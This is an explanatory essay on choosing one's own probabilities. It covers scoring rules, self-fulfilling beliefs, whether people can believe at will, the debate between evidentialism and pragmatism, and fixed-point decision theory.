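# Choosing one's own probabilities, and beliefs that are rewarded for being held

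## What it means to choose a probability

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In the standard version, the agent already has a view of how likely the various possibilities are and how good or bad each result would be. A rule combines these into a ranking of the available actions. The agent bases her probabilities on her evidence rather than choosing them for their usefulness.

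Some beliefs are useful to have, though. A patient who expects to recover may sleep better as a result, and may even recover sooner. Philosophers and economists have therefore asked what happens when an agent can choose her probabilities as well as her actions, and several have proposed rules for choosing them. The rules disagree, partly because beliefs can bring benefits in different ways. To understand where they disagree, a reader needs some standard concepts: what a degree of belief is, how evidence changes it, how it affects decisions, and how to measure its distance from the truth.

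### Degrees of belief and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will arrive on time has credence 0.8 in that proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with credence 0.8 should find it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. But a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse the ticket even at $20 and still be very confident that it would win. A betting price is therefore at best a rough measure of a credence, and a payment can change what people bet or say without changing what they believe.

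Credences in a set of rival possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, should be non-negative and add up to 1. One argument for this norm, which philosophers call probabilism, uses bets. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so she spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

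Evidence changes credences by conditionalisation: one's new credence equals one's old credence conditional on the evidence just learned. Suppose that a walker, before opening the curtains, has these credences:

| | Rain later | Dry all day |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clear sky | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. She opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, so her credence in both clear-sky possibilities drops to zero. Her credences in the two cloudy possibilities added up to 0.5, so she doubles each to make them add up to 1, and her credence in rain becomes 0.6. She would get the same result by dividing her old credence in clouds and rain together by her old credence in clouds: 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Doubling preserves the old ratio of 3 to 2 between the two cloudy possibilities, which is reasonable because seeing clouds fits both equally well. The calculation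 doesn't depend on whether she would like it to rain.

A person has some freedom in her priors, the credences she holds before any evidence. Bayesians (roughly, people who accept the two norms above) disagree about how far rationality fixes them. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. But even if any coherent prior is allowed, a theory of chosen probabilities would still have to supply a method for finding the one that brings the greatest reward.

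### From credences to actions

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will come about, and the standard advice is to take the action with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the structure with a stroll in uncertain weather. With some invented utilities, the walker's problem looks like this:

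| | Utility if dry | Utility if rain | Expected utility, credence in rain 0.4 | Expected utility, credence in rain 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Stroll with umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before opening the curtains, she should plan to leave the umbrella at home, but once she sees the clouds, she should take it. The better choice changes at a credence of exactly 0.5.

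The best-known theory of this kind, at least among economists, is Leonard Savage's, published in 1954. Savage distinguished outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states of the world, which she is uncertain about and can't control. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Credences attach to the states and are used only to weight the outcomes. In this scheme, taking an umbrella is an act, but being 0.6 confident of rain is not. Savage also proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, so an observer could in principle work out her credences from her preferences. Since her preferences already determine her credences, she can hardly choose them separately.

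Savage's scheme also needs the probabilities of the states to be independent of the acts, because of an axiom called the sure-thing principle. This principle lets an agent comparing two acts ignore every state in which both lead to the same outcome. Ignoring those states is sensible if the acts do not affect the probabilities, but if one act makes a good shared outcome more likely, that is a reason to prefer that act. In the encyclopedia's example, a smoker is deciding whether to quit. A long life and a short one cannot serve as the states, because smoking affects which of them comes about. The scheme needs states that smoking does not affect, such as how this person's body is disposed to react to smoke.

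If the agent's act is "adopt credence 0.9 that I will recover" instead of "take the umbrella", and confidence helps recovery, then the states "recovers" and "does not recover" depend on which act she chooses, and Savage's formula does not apply to the problem as described. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory drops the requirement that states be independent of acts, and weights the outcomes of each act by their probabilities conditional on that act. Adopting a credence can then be treated like any other act, but the agent still needs background credences. To judge how likely she would be to recover, given that she adopted credence 0.9, she must use a probability function she already has. If she could choose that function too, she would have no standard left to choose by. Writers on the subject usually stop this regress by stipulating that the agent knows a response function, which takes the credence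 she adopts and returns the chance the event then has.

An epistemic decision theory treats adopting credences as an act and judges it by expected accuracy. Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that early versions inherited Savage's restriction to cases in which the probabilities of states do not depend on the credences adopted. Without that restriction, asking how well a set of credences fits the world can give a different answer from asking how much accuracy a person would produce by coming to hold it. Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a god whose belief that there is light brings the light about. The belief is valuable as soon as it is true, but on their view it gets no extra epistemic credit for having caused the light. They conclude that epistemic rationality is a matter of fit. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, by contrast,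 are willing to apply versions of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, to the choice of credences.

### Scoring a credence

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth value of the proposition, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The most common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth value. The penalty for a credence q is (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false, so lower is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) negates the scores and adds them up over all the propositions on which the agent has an opinion, while *Accuracy and the Imps* keeps them as penalties and takes the average. For a single proposition, the same credence does best under both conventions.

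Suppose that the proposition has a true chance p. The expected penalty for holding credence q is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplied out, this is p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two pq² terms cancel and leave q² − 2pq + p, which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the cost of missing the chance, and it vanishes only at q = p. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself: it is greatest for a fair coin and zero for a certainty, and the choice of q has no effect on it. For the walker's rain, with p = 0.6, the figures are:

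| Credence in rain | Penalty if rain | Penalty if dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Small misses are cheap and large ones are not, because the cost grows with the square of the gap.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score, calculated from their own probability, only by stating that probability. The Brier score is strictly proper, as the derivation above shows. So is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the credence given to whatever turned out true. Many natural-looking scores are not strictly proper. For example, suppose the penalty were the distance between credence and truth value, rather than its square. A forecaster who thought rain 60% likely (p = 0.6) and stated a credence of q would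 have an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest when they say rain is certain (q = 1).

Joyce argues that any legitimate measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. He holds that for every coherent set of credences, there is some body of evidence that makes that set the only rational response. But if a measure is not strictly proper, someone with coherent credences would expect a different set to score at least as well, and could switch to it without having learned anything. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Pettigrew has defended it.

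All of this treats p as a constant while q varies. Let f be the response function, so that the chance is f(q), and the expected penalty becomes

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The second term now depends on q. An agent can reduce her penalty by matching the chance, but also by pushing the chance towards 0 or 1, where the outcome is less uncertain. These two aims may favour different credences. Strict propriety assumes that stating a probability does not affect the event, so it gives no guidance on how to trade one aim against the other.

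### Four ways a belief can pay

Beliefs most ordinarily have effects because people act on them. A walker who rightly expects rain takes an umbrella and stays dry. She gains nothing in such cases by choosing a credence for its effects, as a small model shows. Suppose someone offers her a ticket worth $1 if it rains, at a price t drawn uniformly from between $0 and $1, and she buys whenever t is below her credence q. If the true chance of rain is p, her expected profit is the integral of (p − t) from 0 to q, which is pq − q²/2. This is greatest at q = p. Any other credence lowers her expected profit by (q − p)²/2, which is half of the avoidable part of the Brier penalty. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the reduction is 4.5 cents per ticket offered. Benjamin Levinstein generalizes this idea, building on technical results by Mark Schervish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he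 values a credence by the decisions it leads to, which yields strictly proper scores.

The result depends on the range of prices. A person who faces one decision with one threshold has more room for error. The walker takes her umbrella at any credence in rain above 0.5, so she does no worse with a credence of 0.95 than with the correct 0.6. An inaccurate belief does practical harm only where it changes a decision, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to hold such a belief for some other reason.

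A belief can also change the chance of the event it is about. A speaker may give a better talk because she is confident that it will go well. The effect may well come about through her conduct, but unlike in the umbrella case, the chance p itself changes with q. Evidence about how well her talks go is not enough to determine what her credence should be, since how well this one goes depends partly on the credence she chooses. She also needs to know the response function, which may have more than one fixed point, meaning more than one credence that would be correct if she held it.

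A belief may also change the truth of other things that one believes. Konek and Levinstein discuss Hilary Greaves's case of Emily, who sees a child playing in front of her. If she gives credence 0 to the child's being there, ten more children are certain to come out and play, and she can be exactly right about all ten. The response function in this case links her credence in one proposition to the chances of others. A score for a single proposition cannot capture this trade-off, so she would need to compare whole sets of credences and decide whether accuracy about some propositions may make up for inaccuracy about another.

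Finally, the reward may attach to the belief directly. Somebody who expects a good holiday enjoys the prospect today, even if the airline cancels the flight tomorrow. Economists call this pleasure, or the distress of expecting something bad, anticipatory utility. The reward can also be money, as when an employer pays a bonus to staff who are confident in the firm's plans. These are belief-dependent rewards, benefits that depend on what the agent believes, whatever then happens in the world. A belief that brings its holder such a reward is a self-rewarding belief, and the reward is an incentive to hold it regardless of evidence. Holding the belief doesn't change the chance of the event, so raising the credence above that chance makes the believer less accurate. Any case for doing so has to weigh the pleasure or the payment against the harm from bad decisions that may follow, and a measure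 of accuracy doesn't determine how to weigh them.

The right procedure therefore depends on how the belief benefits the agent. If it benefits her only by guiding her actions, she should only conditionalise on her evidence. Otherwise, she must know how her credence affects the event, her other beliefs or her welfare before she can determine which credence is best. Real cases mix these effects. A patient's confidence that she will recover may cheer her up, keep her doing her exercises and lead her to let her insurance lapse. The exercises raise her chance of recovery, and so raise the credence that would be accurate. Her good mood doesn't affect that chance, and letting the insurance lapse is a mistake if her confidence exceeds the chance by enough to change her decision.

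## Whether one can, and should, believe for a reward

Suppose a patient's evidence supports credence 0.6 in her recovery, but she would be better off with credence 0.9. Knowing this does her no good unless she can adopt the higher credence, and even if she can, perhaps she should not. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people can, and should, believe something because believing it would benefit them, though mostly about yes-or-no belief rather than credences.

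### Direct and indirect control

Boespflug and Jackson (2024), in *Doxastic Voluntarism*, define direct control as the ability to bring something about "just like that", without having to do anything else. Most people can raise an arm this way, but they control preparing dinner only indirectly, because it takes several steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* reports a consensus that people can control some of their beliefs indirectly, for example by doing research, but disagreement about whether they can control any directly. According to Boespflug and Jackson, almost no current author thinks that all beliefs are voluntary.

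Some indirect methods are ordinary. Richard Feldman points out that anyone who wants to believe that the lights in her office are on can switch them on. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, describes someone who cannot sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. She wants to believe they are safe, so she phones them. Her wish for sleep is a good reason to call, but whether she comes to believe they are safe depends on what she finds out.

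Neither method helps someone who wants a belief that the facts do not support. She would have to interfere with her own judgment, perhaps by looking only at favourable evidence or by spending time with people who already hold the belief. Philosophers also imagine pills that produce a belief and erase the memory of taking them. The real methods are unreliable and imprecise. A patient who dwells on encouraging stories may become more confident, but she can hardly tell in advance whether her confidence will stop at 0.7 or 0.9.

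People sometimes say that they "chose to believe" something. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023), in *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?*, present experimental data on such talk and conclude that it is compatible with the standard view that people cannot form a belief simply by intending to. David Hume attributed this inability to human nature, holding that people can no more help judging than they can help breathing. If that is the whole explanation, a creature with a different psychology might be able to believe at will, but Bernard Williams argued that no creature could.

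### Williams's argument

Williams's "Deciding to Believe" (1970) starts from the claim that beliefs aim at truth. To believe that it is raining is to take it as true that it is raining. A woman who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether or not they were true, and she would know this. If she willed herself to believe that it was raining, and remembered doing so, she would know that she would be in the same state of mind even if it were not raining. She could not regard that state as information about the weather, so it would not be a belief. She might avoid the problem by forgetting how she had acquired the belief. But she would have to forget every time, and Williams doubted that anyone could know she had an ability if she had to believe that each use of it had never happened.

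Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members sometimes think a belief would be good to have, will themselves to have it, and then forget that they did. They can do this only with propositions for which they already have some evidence, and only if forgetting would not force them to rearrange most of their other beliefs. Each Credamite knows that she has sometimes done this, but she can never point to a current belief and remember willing it, so Williams's last step seems to fail.

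Barbara Winters had given a different reply in 1979, that what sustains a belief need not be what produced it. Someone may first learn from a teacher where the Louvre is, and later see it for herself. Similarly, a person might know that she acquired a belief at will and still regard it as a belief, because she now has evidence for it. Cormick and Edelszten (2023), in *"Believing at will is possible"−or is it?*, object that the teacher's word was already evidence, whereas a decision is not. Winters can explain why the person still believes, but not why the state she willed was a belief in the first place.

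Hieronymi accepts that the Credamites refute the argument as Williams gave it, but she thinks his conclusion is right. She distinguishes two ways of controlling a belief. In evaluative control, a person changes a belief by reconsidering what is true, as when a driver who expects to reach the airport in 45 minutes learns that she must leave at rush hour and revises her estimate. In managerial control, a person acts on a belief as she might act on a coffee cup, to get it into the condition she prefers. Someone who finds that a belief would be good to have may form the intention to produce it, but she has not yet answered the question whether it is true. A Credamite can carry out that intention instantly, but on Hieronymi's account she still makes herself believe, which is different from believing at will.

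If Hieronymi is right, a person can still end up with the credence that pays best, but not by finding the payment convincing. This restriction matters less than it first appears for a theory of chosen credences, which needs only some way for a person to reach the chosen credence. Opposition to direct control is also not quite unanimous. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* describes the view that belief is involuntary as close to orthodoxy, but argues that the usual objections leave open one way of believing at will.

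### Laila and the mind reader

Williams's argument is weakest for beliefs that make themselves true. In an example from Reaber's *Rational Feedback*, someone plans to ask his classmate Laila on a date. She can tell from his demeanour what he expects, and she will say yes if and only if he thinks she will. Suppose he knows this and can simply make himself believe that she will say yes.

Williams assumed that a belief acquired at will could be acquired whether or not it was true. That assumption fails here, because the belief that Laila will say yes cannot be false if he has it. He can remember choosing the belief and still have good reason to hold it, since his having it is excellent evidence that she will say yes. He could equally well believe that she will say no, and he would be right about that too. Suspending judgment is not a neutral option, because Laila will say no if he has no opinion,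 and he knows enough to work that out.

Someone may consider a belief that would be true if he formed it, while his evidence beforehand does not favour either answer. David Velleman holds that he may still form the belief. Velleman argues that rules of justification exist to help people believe truths rather than falsehoods, and that a rule against forming such a belief does not prevent any error. His critics say a rational belief must be a response to evidence. Reaber finds few arguments on either side but leans towards Velleman, because he cannot see what the critics' rule is good for. It does not promote truth, accuracy, reliability or calibration (the match between credences and how often events happen).

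A monetary reward can also make a belief true because someone holds it. Mark Johnston imagined an offer of a million dollars to anyone who can get himself to believe that he will be a millionaire. In Rik Peels's *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015), a mind reader called Dr. Transparent pays $10 to whoever believes that he will pay them $10. Cormick and Edelszten explain that Peels goes further than Johnston because his subject knows beforehand that her belief will be true, whether she decides to believe that she will be paid or that she won't. Peels concludes that she can choose either belief without ignoring the truth.

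Gregory Antill objects that Peels conflates showing that a believer would be believing something true with showing that the proposition itself is true. Usually the two go together. To show that I would be right to believe that the solar system has eight planets, I have to show that it has eight planets. But the belief that Dr. Transparent will pay and the belief that he will not are each self-fulfilling. If that showed that he will pay, it would equally show that he will not, and both cannot be true. Cormick and Edelszten think that Peels can avoid this objection by claiming only that the subject may believe either proposition, not that she has proof of both.

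Their own objection concerns the moment she chooses. Just before it, she regards payment and non-payment as equally well supported and believes neither. Peels says that choosing does not change her evidence. They ask what, in that case, makes her new state a belief rather than a sentence she is repeating in her head. She can notice a moment later that she has the belief and infer that Dr. Transparent will pay, but by then she is responding to evidence in the normal way.

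This objection works only if there is a delay between having a belief and knowing that one has it. Reaber assumes for most of his paper that there is no delay, so the subject gains evidence of payment at the moment she starts to believe in it. On that assumption, Peels would be wrong that her evidence stays the same, but Cormick and Edelszten would also be wrong that nothing distinguishes the two moments. Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, compares the defences of Velleman and Peels with one by Andrew Reisner that relies on suspending judgment, and examines Antill's critique of them.

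Credences raise the same issue, and in one of Reaber's cases choosing a credence is very close to making an ordinary decision. The king of Mars holds you captive as his adviser. Every morning you read a prisoner's file, and the king finds out your credence that the prisoner will be executed and makes that the chance of execution. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point of the response function and would be correct if you held it. Reaber suspects that at first you would be unable to match your credences to your wishes, but that after many days you might come to think of yourself as simply deciding each prisoner's fate. He compares this with deciding to press 7 on a remote control and so coming to believe that you will be watching channel seven, and he leaves open whether the two differ in any important way.

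Laila could also be contrary and say yes if and only if her classmate does not expect her to. If he expects a yes, he knows that his expectation will lead her to say no, and if he does not, he knows that she will say yes. He therefore cannot settle on any view, even if he is free to choose his beliefs.

### Pascal, Clifford and James

The most famous argument for believing something because of a reward is Blaise Pascal's wager, from his *Pensées* (1670). Pascal addressed people who did not believe in God and argued that it would be prudent to. Let p be such a person's credence that God exists, and c the finite cost of a religious life. If believing brings infinite happiness in case God exists, its expected utility is

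p × ∞ − c,

which is infinite for any p above zero. A credence of one in a million is as good as a credence of a half. This is more than Pascal needs, and it causes trouble: a plan to toss a coin and become religious only if it lands heads has infinite expected utility as well. With a large but finite reward V, belief is worth its cost only if pV exceeds c, so p matters again.

Pascal's calculation starts from the unbeliever's present credence, and he uses it to argue for adopting a different one, without offering any evidence that God exists. He did not expect the calculation to produce belief by itself. He advised unbelievers to do what believers do, such as taking holy water and having masses said, and expected belief to follow. Bringing about belief in this way is managerial control, in Hieronymi's terms.

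William Clifford thought that such methods were wrong. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) he described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. The owner sincerely believed that it was safe, but Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. He thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concluded from cases like this that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

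William James answered him in "The Will to Believe" (1896). James argued that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing until the evidence is in will make few mistakes but will also miss many truths. He allowed people to let their feelings decide what they believe, but only when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is live (the person could seriously accept either option), forced (she cannot avoid choosing) and momentous. He thought it usually better to wait for evidence on scientific questions.

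His best examples are tasks that need confidence and friendships that need trust. A man who waits for proof that others like him before he shows any warmth will probably never be liked. Suppose that a singer's chance of passing an audition is 0.8 if she has credence 0.8 that she will pass, and 0.4 if she has credence 0.4. If she waits for independent evidence before becoming confident, she may halve her chance of passing.

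But the singer is not much of an exception to Clifford's rule. If she knows the figures and how confident she is, then once she has credence 0.8, her evidence supports exactly that credence. James also wanted to defend religious faith, but the parallel is weaker there, because the singer's confidence helps her to pass, while an unbeliever's conversion does not bring God into existence. James argued instead that the evidence about God might be available only to people who already believe. Even if so, the convert has no assurance beforehand that the evidence will be favourable.

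### The wrong kind of reason

Clifford's modern successors are called evidentialists. The form of evidentialism relevant here holds that only evidence for a proposition is a reason to believe it. Its defenders include Thomas Kelly and Nishi Shah. Shah relies on the fact that someone who asks herself whether to believe that it will rain finds herself asking whether it will rain, and a prize for believing in rain has no bearing on that question.

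Hieronymi explains the point by defining a reason as a consideration that bears on some question. For example, the fact that the butler wanted revenge bears on the question of whether he committed the murder. Suppose that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but you don't think he is, and you are a terrible liar. You have an overwhelming reason to want to believe that he is innocent. But if you find this reason convincing, you come to believe only that it would be good to believe him innocent. You can accept that completely and still think he did it.

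Philosophers say that the benefit of holding a belief is the wrong kind of reason to hold it, because the benefit shows that the belief would be good to have without showing that it is true. One fact can give reasons of both kinds. If it is Friday and a student has an exam on Wednesday, she has plenty of time to study, which is evidence that she will do well. She also has a weekend that she will enjoy more if she expects to do well, but that isn't evidence that she will.

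Pragmatists reject this restriction on reasons. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard argues that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" If people should perform the available act with the highest expected value, they should also hold the available belief with the highest expected value. In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), she compares believing a proposition with wearing a raincoat. On her view, evidence still matters because true beliefs are usually useful.

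Rinard counts a belief as an option for someone only if that person has direct or indirect control over whether they hold it. Many ordinary options involve only indirect control. For example, people deliberate about whether to live in the country, although nobody can start living there just by deciding to. Rinard also limits her thesis to the sense of "should" that guides deliberation, in which concluding that one should do something properly settles whether to do it. An evidentialist who says that one should not hold a belief, and means only that it fits the evidence badly, may not disagree with Rinard.

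An evidentialist can still object that the prize is a reason to make oneself believe, not a reason for the belief itself. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, replies that recent arguments for evidentialism place demands on reasons that would also rule out practical reasons for action. Pragmatists also point out that people write books for money, even though writing a book requires doing many other things first. By the same reasoning, they argue, someone who undergoes hypnosis to acquire a belief for money can count as believing for money.

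*No practical reasons for belief* (2022) compares such cases with deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes someone to do something, but he does not do it for that reason. In Donald Davidson's standard example, a climber holding another man on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The comparison is not perfect, since the hypnotist's client is carrying out a plan and the climber is not. Hieronymi's account better explains how the client differs from the author who writes for money. The author can mention the money whenever someone asks why she is writing. The client can mention it when asked why she is visiting a hypnotist, but not when asked, after the treatment has worked, why she thinks the proposition is true.

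Belief is not obviously a special case, either. Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, rejects Rinard's charge that evidentialists judge belief by a different standard from everything else, and Hieronymi finds the same pattern in intentions. A government might see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but see no good in retaliating. The deterrent effect gives it a reason to acquire the intention, perhaps by rigging its own bombs to explode at home unless launched, but not a reason to retaliate.

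Practical arguments for pragmatism are unlikely to persuade evidentialists. *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* argues that almost everyone, almost all of the time, has ample practical reason to be a pragmatist rather than an evidentialist. An evidentialist can accept this and reply that these are the wrong kind of reasons for believing pragmatism.

### A million dollars for a plain falsehood

Suppose a billionaire with a reliable mind reader offers $1 million to anyone who believes, at noon tomorrow, that Oslo is the capital of Portugal. The belief will wear off by evening and do no other harm. Unlike Johnston's offer, this one does not help to make the belief true, so Velleman's defence of self-fulfilling beliefs does not apply. Even a Credamite would fail to form the belief, because she can will only beliefs she has some evidence for. James's permission does not cover this belief either,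 because the evidence settles the question.

Someone might still try hypnosis. If a hypnotist charges $10,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the expected prize is $50,000, so the attempt is worth $40,000 on average. Evidentialists and pragmatists can both advise her to pay the hypnotist. If she can find no method that might work, Rinard's principle does not imply that she should have the belief, because having it is not one of her options.

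If the client manages to acquire the rewarded belief, a pragmatist would say that she believes what she should, while an evidentialist would say that she has sensibly given herself a belief she has no reason to hold. The evidentialist's description sounds awkward, and Lee argues in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* that evidentialists can face a genuine dilemma between epistemic and practical rationality even though they deny that there are practical reasons for belief. But pragmatists also have to explain why a person who fully understands the offer and badly wants the money is no closer to thinking that Oslo is in Portugal.

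The two sides can give conflicting advice when someone already holds the rewarded belief. Suppose a man has always thought that Oslo is the capital of Portugal, and will win a million dollars if he still believes it at noon. At five minutes to twelve someone offers him an atlas. Both sides can tell him not to open it, since declining to look is an action and looking could lose him the money. But suppose he has already seen the map and can dismiss it as a misprint until noon. If he conditionalises on what he saw, his credence falls almost to zero and he loses the prize. Equal Treatment, combined with the advice to maximise expected value, implies that he should dismiss the map, whereas evidentialists hold that he should accept what it shows, whatever it costs him.

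According to Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, recent work on how practical matters affect what people ought to believe has produced two main proposals, pragmatism about reasons and "pragmatic encroachment". Encroachment is the more moderate position. Its defenders typically hold that the stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, so a person needs better evidence that a bridge is safe if she is about to drive across it. They do not count a prize as a substitute for evidence, so their view would not justify the man with the atlas in believing for the money, because he has almost no evidence left.

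When someone calculates which credence would serve her best, evidentialists and pragmatists can often accept the same answer and differ only over how to describe it. An evidentialist can call it the credence she should bring about, if she can, and a pragmatist can call it the credence she should have. The atlas case is an exception. With the evidence in front of him, the man can keep the prize only by refusing to learn from it, and an evidentialist cannot describe that refusal as a reasonable way of forming a belief. The problem would be the same if the billionaire's reward were accurate beliefs about other subjects instead of dollars.

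## Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Unlike the man with the atlas, Laila's classmate can choose his belief without dismissing any evidence. He will be right whichever answer he expects, so he might as well expect the one he prefers. Writers on the web forum LessWrong have generalized this into a rule for choosing credences. A person applying it must first work out which credences would be correct if she held them.

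### Credences that would be correct if held

Hilary Greaves, who devised the case of Emily and the children, also described two simpler cases in 2013. In Leap, Bob is thinking of jumping across a chasm. Confidence helps him, because if he jumps with credence x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who seem unsure of themselves, and Alice can't act well enough to fake it. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

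LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-refuting if making it lowers that chance. It also applies the terms to unspoken beliefs. In this sense, Bob's confidence is self-fulfilling and Alice's is self-refuting.

The response function is f(x) = x in Leap and f(x) = 1 − x in Promotion. A fixed point is a credence x for which f(x) = x. Every credence is a fixed point in Leap, so Bob will be right about his chance whatever he believes. In Promotion, the only fixed point is 1/2. If Alice has credence 0.3, her chance is 0.7, so she is too pessimistic. With credence 0.7, she is too optimistic by the same amount.

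Many realistic cases probably fall between these two, with a few fixed points that lie apart from each other. Mennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, gives the example of a placebo that cures people who know it is a placebo, provided they believe it will work. Suppose that a patient takes such a pill whenever she has a migraine, and that if she has credence x in relief, her chance of relief is 3x² − 2x³:

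| Credence in relief | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of relief | 0 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.972 | 1 |

The fixed points are the solutions of 3x² − 2x³ = x. One solution is x = 0. For any other solution, dividing by x and rearranging gives 2x² − 3x + 1 = 0, which factorises as (2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0. The fixed points are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. Between 0 and 1/2 the pill does worse than the patient expects, and between 1/2 and 1 it does better.

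A response function always has a fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in credence never makes the chance jump. For a single proposition, the chance can't be lower than the credence at x = 0 or higher than it at x = 1. On a graph of chance against credence, the curve therefore starts on or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must meet the diagonal along the way. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to any finite number of propositions, even if credence in one of them affects the chances of others. But a curve with a jump can skip over the diagonal. For example, the contrary version of Laila says yes if her classmate's credence is below 1/2 and no otherwise, so he has no fixed point.

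### The best fixed point

Mennen credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with a rule for choosing among fixed points. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, develops the rule under a name that is also Garrabrant's, short for "fixed-point decision theory". FixDT has an epistemic part and an instrumental part. The agent may adopt a credence only if it is a fixed point of her response function. Among the fixed points, she should adopt the one with the highest expected utility, calculated using that same credence. For a single event that she hopes for, she should choose x to maximise

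x · U(it happens) + (1 − x) · U(it does not), subject to f(x) = x.

If relief from a migraine is worth 100 to the patient and continued pain is worth 0, her three fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 50 and 100. FixDT therefore tells her to be certain of relief. It doesn't permit credence 0.9, even though her chance would then be 0.972, because she would be underestimating the pill. The rule gives these results for people who want the event to happen:

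| Case | Response function | Fixed points | Credence FixDT selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | every credence | 1 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Placebo | 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1 |
| Rain on the walker | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row shows an ordinary belief. The walker's opinion doesn't affect the weather, so her response function returns 0.6 whatever she thinks, and she has no choice under FixDT. Demski describes ordinary priors in general as this special case. An agent who began with a prior would already be committed to whatever it implied about the placebo, so in FixDT she begins with a response function and gets her credences by choosing a fixed point.

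The function in FixDT is the agent's own view of how the world would respond to her, and she may be wrong about it. Demski uses this to defend the assumption that the function is continuous. Even if the true response jumps at exactly 1/2, an agent with limited self-knowledge can treat it as changing very steeply but continuously around 1/2, and then she has a fixed point.

Bob's credence determines whether he should jump. Suppose that reaching the other side is worth 10 to him, falling −100 and staying put 0. If x is his credence that he will make the jump, he should jump only if 10x − 100(1 − x) is positive, which requires x to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A credence of 0.8 or 1 would match his actual chance of success, but he should stay put if it is 0.8 and jump if it is 1. He is rational in both cases by the standards of ordinary decision theory, although he ends up with 0 in the first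 and 10 in the second. FixDT adds a reason for him to prefer the second.

### Actions that follow beliefs

Bob makes two decisions, one about his credence and another about whether to jump. Mennen and Demski both suggest merging them by supposing that people do whatever they believe they will do. Take the walker who has seen dark clouds, and has expected utility 5 if she takes her umbrella and 4 if she doesn't. Let a be her credence that she will take it, and suppose that she then takes it with probability a. Every value of a is a fixed point, just as in Leap. Her expected utility is

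5a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + a,

which is greatest at a = 1. FixDT tells her to be certain that she will take the umbrella, and so she takes it. The same calculation works for any set of actions, so FixDT recovers the usual advice to take the action with the highest expected utility.

Demski likes this because the theory no longer needs a list of actions. An arm is just a part of the world that responds to what its owner expects it to do. A general who expects his troops to go where he intends is related to them much as a typist is to her fingers.

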